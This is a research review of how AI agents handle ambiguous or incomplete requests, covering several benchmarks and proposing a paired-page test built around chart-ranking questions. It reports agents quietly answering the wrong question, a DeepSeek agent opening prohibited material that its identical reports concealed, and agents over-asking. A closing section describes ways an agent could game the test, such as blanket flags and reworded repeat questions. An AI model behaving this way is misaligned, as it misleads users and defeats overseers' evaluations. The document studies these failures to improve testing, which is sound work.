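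The context tasks are closest to a question about a chart, because many of them left open which source to use. Unclear context raised the average amount of text the models processed by more than half without improving their results. In one pairing that the researchers examined closely, agents opened a decoy source in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context and in 1.2% of runs with complete instructions. About half of the runs with a decoy still finished the task. An agent that opens several charts can therefore still succeed if it knows which one to base its answer on.

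Omission did more harm than ambiguity in *AM-Bench*, but Pu and colleagues found that vague wording could do more harm than deletion. On office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time when they deleted a detail and 19.2% of the time when they replaced it with a vague phrase, such as "a specific shade of blue" instead of an exact colour code. The researchers suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a gap is easier to notice. The figures measure only how often the agent succeeded, so they don't test that explanation.

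The two results are compatible because the researchers altered the instructions differently. An ambiguous instruction in *AM-Bench* often kept part of the original information, while a vague phrase could hide that the necessary detail was missing. Similarly, "Is it first on the main chart?" may be riskier than "Is it first?" because "the main chart" seems to specify a chart, and an agent may apply it to whichever chart it opens first.

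### Finished work that answers the wrong question

Some agents competently do a different job from the one the user wanted and give no sign of it. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ambig-DS* with tasks in which an agent builds a statistical model from a table of data. One original task was to predict how many bicycles people would rent, a number stored in a column called "count". The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2" with the same spread of values, and told the agent to predict "value". Nothing in the instructions or the data showed which column was right.

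Across 51 tasks of this kind, five models predicted the wrong quantity in 39% to 63% of runs. Their programs ran and produced results in the right format, which the scoring software accepted. An agent guessing between two equally plausible columns would be wrong about half the time, so the error rates alone are weak evidence of the agents' skill.

More worryingly, the agents rarely told users what choice they had made. They couldn't ask questions in these runs, but they could have added a note to their answers. At most 4% of final answers contained a note that would have let a user correct the choice, even though some agents had recognised the ambiguity in their working. An agent that checks facts overnight is in much the same position. It can't ask, but it can still write "on the US chart" in its answer.

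When the researchers let the agent ask one question before starting work, the share of runs with the wrong target fell from 39% to 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 63% to 24% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.32 to 0.52, compared with 0.61 on the original tasks. Another model answered the question, always truthfully, and revealed the target only if the agent explicitly asked about it. A real user might answer more vaguely, but might also reveal the target even if the question was badly worded.

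*AM-Bench* includes a case in which the finished product didn't show whether the agent had broken the rules. A DeepSeek model wrote a report on website traffic in 12 runs, half with complete instructions and half with an ambiguous constraint. It opened prohibited material in five of the runs, but all 12 reports were identical, character for character. Only the record of the agent's actions showed the difference. A reply of "yes, it's number one" can hide a mistake in the same way, because it doesn't show which country's chart the agent read.

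### How often agents ask

Pu and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much and the Gemini models as asking too little. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked the simulated user a question in 97% of its runs, Gemini 3 Pro in 63%, and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. A language model that reviewed the questions judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the runs where it asked anything.

The two models differ less in under-asking, which the reviewing model found in 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs with questions and 21% of GPT-5.2's. An agent can ask too much and too little in the same run, for example by asking about a report's format but not which data to use.

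GPT-5.2's questions often helped. On the software repairs, they raised its success rate from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing. Some of the smaller gains in the study may be noise, since Gemini 3 Flash's score for partial progress on the repairs was seven points higher when it could ask questions, even though it asked none.

The same model can ask questions more often in one setting than in another. Gulati and colleagues also let agents question a simulated user during office tasks from the same simulated company, and three models appear in both studies. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

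| Model | Pu and colleagues | Gulati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 0% |

The order is the same in both studies, but the rates differ greatly. Gulati and colleagues used seven of the original tasks and Pu and colleagues used 13, which may explain part of the gap. So a developer who reads that Claude asks in 79% of incomplete tasks can't expect the same rate in a different product.

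Instructions about the user's time also change how often an agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions or that the user was a busy executive. It asked the attentive user 266 questions and the executive 124. Asking questions raised its partial-progress score by 25.6 points with the attentive user and 16.7 with the executive. The agent used some discretion, asking about once per run when the missing detail was outcome-critical and the user was available, but only 0.22 times when the detail was benign and the user was busy.

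Such instructions work better for some kinds of gap than for others. Stoisser and colleagues tested one prompt that encouraged questions and another that discouraged them. Under the discouraging prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions on 94% of the tasks with two possible targets and on none of the clear ones, which is close to ideal. But in a second set of tasks, where the instructions didn't say how the work would be scored, the same prompt stopped GPT-5.4 from asking at all, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 5% of cases. The encouraging prompt produced more useful questions but also many needless ones. On clear tasks with a stated target, 88% of Haiku's questions were about style.

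Ambiguity is easier to notice when two columns have nearly identical names than when a scoring rule is missing, because an agent can easily fill in the rule it usually uses. A missing country is probably more like a missing scoring rule. An agent asked "Is it number one?" sees no competing labels, and the chart it opens looks complete. A prompt that works well when an agent meets two people with the same name may therefore fail when the question doesn't specify a country.

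How often agents ask for missing information depends on the harness as well as the model. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks under the harness NullClaw, but in 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three. Requests were uncommon even though the study included newer models than the other studies, among them two versions of GPT-5.6.

### Why more questions don't always help

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* reports that asking more questions did not reliably lead to better answers. On AmbigQA, a set of search questions with several possible meanings, GPT-5.4 answered 63.47% correctly with no guidance about ambiguity and 59.80% when told to ask about any ambiguity it found, even though its conversations were more than twice as long. The instruction to ask also lowered accuracy on database queries, from 66.20% to 61.66%, but raised it slightly on requests to draw charts from data,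 from 69.48% to 70.06%.

The gap on AmbigQA is probably real, because accuracy varied by only about 0.9 points when the researchers repeated their tests with another prompt. The difference on charts is small enough to be chance. Accuracy was probably lower partly because some conversations never reached an answer. Each could last at most ten turns, and the researchers describe cases in which the model kept dividing a point into finer ones after the user had settled it.

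These accuracy figures would be misleading if applied to an agent that works alone, because the simulated user corrected wrong assumptions. A model could start with the wrong country and still receive full credit.

The researchers' list of common wrong assumptions is more directly useful. Models answered for the United States when the user meant the United Kingdom, ignored a date such as "as of 2017", and returned a team when the user wanted a league. An agent answering a question about a ranking could make any of these mistakes, and it can check for them before it replies.

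A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from 500 bug reports and had models ask about the missing details. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to have four features, shown here with the researchers' examples and equivalent ones for a chart.

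| Feature | Easier to answer | Harder to answer | About a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence the user has | "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) | "What is the middleware execution order?" | "Can you send the link you saw?" |
| Asks for a specific value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" | "Which country's chart?" |
| Covers a small part of the problem | A request for a ten-line example | "Describe your entire architecture" | "Overall, or true crime only?" |
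| Asks for something the user can do | Run a test and share the output | "What would happen if you refactored?" | "Which country does the menu show on your screen?" |

By the same standard, an agent should not ask a user whether Spotify's ranking reflects listeners or streams, because the user is unlikely to know and the agent can look it up. Asking for the link is useful because it can reveal a reading the agent hasn't considered, such as the true crime chart in the advertisement for *Slow Train*.

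Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model to ask relevant, varied and answerable questions. A separate coding agent received the replies and tried to repair the software. It succeeded on 22.4% of 250 incomplete reports with no questions, 35.6% with an average of 5.1 questions from GPT-5, and 36.8% with 3.0 questions from the trained model. The last two success rates differ by only three repairs, so the trained model's main advantage was that it needed fewer questions.

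When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions from training, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its instructions. That is doubtful as a full explanation, because in their results the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 Nano reached 29.6% success with almost the same share. Something else about the questions must also have changed.

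The timing of a question can matter too, but the evidence is weaker than Gulati and colleagues suggest. They found that GPT-5.2 first asked after 43% of its steps on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 50%, and they concluded that no model asks at the best time. But they estimated the best time to ask about a goal mainly from the tool-use tasks, while they measured the models' own timing on the office tasks. On the office tasks, agents succeeded in 8% to 12% of cases no matter when they learned the goal, and in 12% if they never learned it, so asking about the goal earlier might have made no difference.

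Their measure of wasted effort is easier to interpret. On office tasks, agents that received the missing detail after 90% of their steps had spent 21.7% of their earlier steps on actions a fully informed agent did not take. Looking at the wrong country's chart wastes only one page visit.

### When no test catches the mistake

With no test to expose a wrong reading of a chart question, a user may not notice how often an agent misunderstands, because two readings can lead to the same yes or no. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong reading half the time, roughly as the agents in *Ambig-DS* did, and that the readings agree in 70% of cases. If it reads every chart correctly, the share of wrong answers is

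0.5 × 0.3 = 15%.

A user who later checked the answers would find 85% correct and might reasonably conclude that the agent usually understands the questions, although it misunderstood half of them. The agent would do much worse if the user started asking for exact ranks, because ranks differ between countries more often than yes-or-no answers do.

Most of these experiments also left out conditional answers, such as "yes in the United States, no in the United Kingdom". The scoring software in *Ambig-DS* accepted only one submission per task. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* excluded replies that cover several meanings at once, and treated each answer in such a reply as a separate assumption. These results can therefore help a developer choose between asking and guessing, but not determine whether either is better than a conditional answer.

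## Testing an agent's judgement about ambiguity

Most tests of agents compare each reply with a correct answer. This is awkward for ambiguous questions, because the ones worth testing are those on which careful people disagree. Suppose a tester decides that "Is *Slow Train* number one on Spotify?" refers to the American chart. An agent that reports the British chart then fails, although some users would have meant that chart. If the tester drops the question because people disagree about it, the test no longer covers the kind of question it was meant for.

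A tester can get around this problem by storing several accepted readings with an answer for each, by using the spread of human judgements as the target, or by calling a question ambiguous only when its readings lead to different answers.

### Storing several accepted answers

*RealWebAssist* is a test built from 1,885 spoken instructions that ten people gave to an assistant operating a browser. When several clicks would have done what the person wanted, Ye, Shi and colleagues marked every correct region of the screen, so the test accepts any of them. For example, an assistant told to close all the current tabs can begin with any tab. The correct clicks all carry out the same intention, which helps explain how three annotators could agree on every item. The possible answers to *Slow Train* reflect different intentions.

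Storing several answers also works badly for yes-or-no questions. *Slow Train* is first on the American chart and 14th on the British one, so the accepted answers are "yes" and "no", and an agent that gives only one of those words is always marked correct. The tester has to require the agent to state how it interpreted the question, and accept "yes" only if it names the American chart.

The list of readings may also be incomplete. If the tester never considered the true crime chart, an agent that checks it would fail the test. People therefore need to review unexpected readings and add the reasonable ones to the list.

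### Using human disagreement as the target

Testers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' replies, and check the judge by comparing its grades with people's. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examined what happens to this check when more than one grade is reasonable. They distinguish forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option, from a response set, in which the rater selects every option they consider reasonable. They describe the forced choices as

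O = F × E × θ.

Here θ is the share of raters who would accept each set of options after careful thought. E describes how often raters make mistakes, and F describes how they choose when they accept more than one option. O is the result the tester sees.

Groups that differ in which answers they accept can produce the same O. Suppose everyone in one group would accept either country's chart for *Slow Train*, but 80% pick the American one when forced to choose. In another group, 80% accept only the American chart and 20% only the British one. Both groups split 80% to 20% under forced choice, but an answer about the American chart would satisfy everyone in the first group and only 80% of the second.

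Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models judge whether online comments were toxic. The model that looked best under the usual check performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for multiple reasonable grades. The size of that gap may be specific to toxicity, but a tester can easily copy the remedy by asking annotators to tick every country they would accept instead of choosing one.

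Averaging people's judgements can create a reading that nobody holds. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three language models marked essays from the Thai bar exam. On three contested marks, one examiner read the marking rules strictly, two chose a higher band, and the models chose a band in between. In the case the researchers analysed closely, the examiners and models agreed about which citation the candidate had left out and disagreed only about how to apply the rules. An average of the examiners' marks would have fallen between the two human readings, and the models would have looked more accurate against that average than against either reading.

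A judge can also disagree with people because it doesn't know their conventions. The automatic judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) came closest to human raters when the marking scheme pointed to something visible in the text. They did worse when a mark depended on background knowledge, such as how learners of English usually write. The study could not separate missing background knowledge from other causes, such as a tendency to avoid top marks. Chart questions have the same problem if every annotator lives in the United States, because they may all assume the American chart without noticing. Annotators should therefore come from several countries.

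### Comparing the outcomes

Pu and colleagues derive their ambiguity labels from what happens when agents attempt a task. For a chart question, the tester can look up the answer under each accepted reading and see whether the answers match, without running any agents.

The label can then change from day to day. *Slow Train* needs a flag while its American and British ranks lead to different answers, but no longer needs one if it reaches first place in both countries.

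Comparing outcomes doesn't settle which readings belong on the list, so the three methods work best together. Annotators tick the readings they would accept, saved pages supply the answer for each, and the tester requires the agent to flag the ambiguity only where those answers differ.

### Why web benchmarks remove ambiguity

Most web benchmarks instead try to make every task clear. A program can then score thousands of runs cheaply, and a failure is more likely to reflect a mistake by the agent than an unclear question.

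The WebArena benchmark shows why developers do this. It is widely used and has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty scoring rules. For one baseline agent, the changes reduced false negatives (successful runs that the scoring program had rejected) by about 11%. The new rules also catch some false successes. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains that the original program could pass an agent that opened the right page but never retrieved the requested data.

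Agents now reply in a fixed format with an explicit status code. The codes cover success, an action that is not allowed, a lack of permission, something not found, invalid data and an unknown error. They replace a catch-all "N/A", which did not distinguish an agent that found nothing from one that lacked access. But no code is for a request with two readings. The format has a field for explaining errors, but it must be empty when the agent reports success, so an agent that assumes the request is about the American chart and answers it has no field for stating that assumption.

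*WebArena Verified* therefore can't measure whether an agent notices an unclear instruction, asks about it or tells the user what it assumed. The original WebArena didn't measure this well either, because it expected one answer even when the instruction was ambiguous. A tester could still use the original's unclear instructions by pairing each one with its clarified version and checking whether an agent asks about the unclear version but not the clear one.

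Developers also remove questions when pages change. *Web$hell* (2026), a study of how agents access the web, used WebWalkerQA, a set of questions that agents answer by following links from a starting page. The researchers excluded questions whose pages had become inaccessible or no longer contained the evidence, leaving 420 questions. Excluding them makes the accuracy score fairer, but it removes the cases in which an agent should look for an archived copy or report that it could not establish the answer.

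### How well automatic judges agree with people

Automatic scoring makes mistakes even when tasks are clear. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's failed runs on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. The table shows how many tasks were counted as completed by the original scoring program and how many after human review. In every run, the agent had a running memory of its progress, and in some it also had written guidance on how to do the task.

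| Set-up | Original score | After review | Successes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| 15 actions, with guidance | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| 25 actions | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| 25 actions, with guidance | 51 | 63 | 12 |

Between 8% and 11% of the program's rejections were mistaken, often because a correct answer was in an unexpected format. These errors also distorted comparisons. Without guidance, the agent appeared to complete six fewer tasks when allowed 25 actions instead of 15, but after review the difference was one task. Gan and colleagues reviewed only the failures, so their corrections could only raise scores.

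*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) also tested automatic judges of web agents and found that rule-based programs can undercount successes, according to Gan and colleagues. On WebVoyager, automatic methods disagreed with a human annotator in 20% to 40% of cases, according to research that Akkil and colleagues cite.

A high agreement rate can be less impressive than it looks. Ishmam and Marino (2026) report 99.87% agreement between GPT-5.1 and the scoring rules for *TimeWarp*, a benchmark that shows agents the same websites in several designs. Both scoring methods are automatic, so the figure doesn't measure agreement with people. GPT-5.1 also appears to have judged 757 of the 768 runs successful. If so, a program that marked every run successful without checking it would have agreed with GPT-5.1 98.6% of the time.

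Flags are probably harder to score than completed tasks, because a judge has to decide whether a sentence such as "rankings can vary" counts as a real warning to the user. A tester should therefore compare the judge's decisions about flags with people's, and report its errors on needed and needless flags separately.

### Benchmarks that leave information out

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) penalizes both needless questions and failures to ask. It uses 300 adapted tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Each contains three to five "blockers", which are pieces of information that are missing (42%), ambiguous (36%) or contradictory (22%). One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick".

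An agent can question a simulated person, a language model that reveals a detail only if the question targets a blocker. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. The main score, Ask-F1, combines them:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 stays low unless precision and recall are both reasonably high. An agent that asks 50 questions to uncover four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

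Many of the gaps appear only once the agent starts work. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests but no access to the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Similarly, an agent may not realise that a chart varies by country until it opens the page and sees the menu.

When given all the information, the four models in the main experiment solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. The table shows results for five models when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

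| Model | Tasks solved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 23% | 42% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 than GLM-5.1 but solved fewer than half as many tasks. Its questions were better targeted, but it found too few of the blockers, and an agent needs the answer to every blocker to complete a task.

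Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.67%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33%, apparently for tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Part of the rise may come from a change in the test, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper. But the newest models score about twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard, so most of the improvement is probably real.

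The simulated person also makes errors. In a comparison with human labels, it recognised 91% of relevant questions. If its mistakes were independent, an agent that asked one relevant question about each of four blockers would receive all four answers only about 69% of the time (0.91⁴), though it could rephrase a rejected question.

HiL-Bench avoids disagreement by requiring each blocker to have one unambiguous resolution, which the simulated person knows. It can therefore measure whether an agent asks for a fact that somebody knows, but not how it handles a question that reasonable people would answer differently. Every task also contains blockers, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would carry out a fully clear request without asking unnecessary questions.

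Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the same choices for web search in *InteractComp*. Each of their 210 questions uses only facts shared by a little-known target and a more famous alternative. Only the target counts as correct, although both fit the question. The best of 17 models answered 13.73% correctly when it could search and ask yes-or-no questions, while the best score with the missing details supplied was 71.50%. Making models ask before answering raised accuracy from 14% to 40%. The scores are out of date because the models are from 2025 or earlier, but the design still rewards an agent that treats every question as ambiguous.

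### How the cost of a mistake changes the ranking

Even with agreed labels, a tester must decide how bad a missed ambiguity is compared with a needless flag. In an invented test of 100 questions, 40 are ambiguous. Agent X flags 10 questions, of which 8 are ambiguous, and agent Y flags 70, of which 38 are. In the last two rows of the table, each needless flag has a penalty of 1.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
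|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8/10 = 80% | 38/70 = 54% |
| Recall | 8/40 = 20% | 38/40 = 95% |
| F1 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Needless flags | 2 | 32 |
| Missed ambiguities | 32 | 2 |
| Cost at 5 per miss | 2 + 160 = 162 | 32 + 10 = 42 |
| Cost at 0.5 per miss | 2 + 16 = 18 | 32 + 1 = 33 |

Y has a much higher F1 score than X, but the two agents are equally good if a miss is as bad as a needless flag. Y is better if a miss is five times as bad, as it might be when the answer goes into a contract, and X is better if a miss is half as bad, as it might be when the user is just curious.

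The ranking also depends on how common ambiguity is. Suppose only 10 of the 100 questions are ambiguous, and each agent flags ambiguous and clear questions at the same rates as before. X would make about 3 needless flags and miss 8 ambiguities, while Y would make about 48 needless flags and miss 0.5 ambiguities on average. Their F1 scores would be almost equal, at 0.27 and 0.28. If a miss counts five times as much as a needless flag, X would now have the lower total penalty, at 43 to Y's 50.5. A test with an unusually high share of ambiguous questions can therefore favour an agent that would annoy its users in ordinary work.

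Training rewards contain the same kind of choice. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They added a final reward equal to the share of blockers found. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one usually earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. If p is the chance that a question will succeed, asking pays when

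0.55 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p),

or when p is above about 15%. The model's questions and its results both improved, including on the kind of task it had not trained on, though each set of test tasks had only 30 items. A developer whose users dislike interruptions would want a larger penalty.

A tester should publish the numbers of missed and needless flags alongside any combined score, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each kind of error. The tester should also count questions and notes separately, because they demand different amounts of effort from the user. For each question, the tester should record when the agent asked it, since Gulati and colleagues found that the same information can be worth much less late in a task.

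### A proposed test with paired pages

No published benchmark appears to test whether an agent flags a chart question only when its possible readings give different answers. *TimeWarp* has the most useful setup, with 231 goals on three websites, each built in six designs modelled on different periods of the web. The goals and data stay the same across designs, so it tests whether an agent can cope with a new layout, but not whether a second version of the page changes the answer.

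In this proposed design, the tester saves chart pages for several countries and dates, then edits copies to make pairs. The request is always "Is this show number one on Spotify?", and only the British rank changes within each pair.

| Pair | US rank | UK rank | Correct result | Flag needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, readings agree | 1 | 1 | Yes in both | No |
| 1, readings differ | 1 | 14 | Yes in the US, no in the UK | Yes |
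| 2, readings agree | 30 | 41 | No in both | No |
| 2, readings differ | 30 | 1 | No in the US, yes in the UK | Yes |

The wording and the American chart are identical within a pair, so an agent can't tell which version it has until it opens the British chart. The shows should have invented names so a model can't rely on remembered rankings. The site should choose its default country at random, because otherwise an agent could do well by accepting whatever loads first.

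The same test works for ambiguous dates. If the request is about "Monday's chart", the morning and evening copies can agree in one version and differ in the other. Changing the layout doesn't change what the request could mean, so the tester shows each pair in several designs and checks that the answer and the flag don't change with the design.

Some requests should come with a conversation that mentions a British audience. That settles the country, so the right reply to the second version of pair 1 is "no", with nothing flagged. Other requests should ask about a date for which no copy exists, to test whether the agent reports that it can't establish the answer.

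A test needs to score the answer, the flag and the stated assumption separately. The table shows these scores for replies about a show that ranks first in the United States and 14th in the United Kingdom.

| Reply | Answer | Flag | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Wrong, because it isn't true of both charts | Missed | Missing |
| "Yes, on the US chart" | Right | Missed | Present |
| "No, on the US chart" | Wrong | Missed | Present |
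| "Yes in the US, no in the UK" | Right | Present | Present |
| "Rankings can vary by country" | None given | Too vague to count | Missing |

The test counts a reply as a flag only if it tells the user that another reading gives a different answer. Naming the chart in the answer is a light form of flagging, but the test counts it only as a stated assumption. An agent should name the chart even when the readings agree, and if that counted as a flag, the test would penalise the agent for a needless flag each time.

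The tester should also compare each stated assumption with a record of the pages the agent opened. ServiceNow's version of WebArena already saves the network traffic from each run, which would show whether an agent that reported the British rank had loaded the British chart.

### How an agent could game the test

The simplest trick is to flag everything. If a share b of the questions is ambiguous, an agent that does this has an F1 of

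2b / (1 + b).

With 40 ambiguous questions in 100, that is 0.57, far above agent X's 0.32. If every question is ambiguous, it is a perfect score.

Pairs prevent this if the agent earns credit only when it flags the version in which the readings differ and doesn't flag the other. An agent that always flags or never flags then scores zero. If an agent flags at random with probability f, its chance of getting a pair right is f × (1 − f), which is at most 25%.

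A developer could instead train an agent to add a standard warning about countries to every reply. The tester can give no credit for such a warning by requiring the flag to name the other country and its result. An agent might then list the ranks in forty countries, so the tester can also limit the length of replies or count irrelevant readings as needless flags.

An agent can also exploit a test that doesn't penalize questions, by asking for the country every time and never checking whether it matters. Ask-F1 discourages irrelevant questions, but its published formula doesn't exclude relevant questions that the agent repeats in different words. If four of an agent's eight questions are relevant, its precision is 50%. By rewording one of the relevant questions eight more times, it could raise its precision to 12 out of 16, or 75%, without learning anything new. The tester should count each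 point that the agent settles only once.

Developers may also train on the test itself. HiL-Bench keeps 100 of its 300 tasks private for this reason. In a paired-page test, the tester could generate new shows and ranks for every run, but would also have to vary the type of ambiguity. Otherwise an agent could learn to compare two countries whenever it sees a chart and still overlook dates, devices and categories.

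A fixed reply format would make scoring easier, but a box for "other readings that change the answer" reminds the agent to look for them, so the test no longer shows whether it would have done so unprompted. The tester can use the form in half the runs and allow free replies in the other half. If the agent finds the second reading much more often with the form, that would mean it can find that reading but usually doesn't look for it. A developer could partly fix this by adding the same box to the product.
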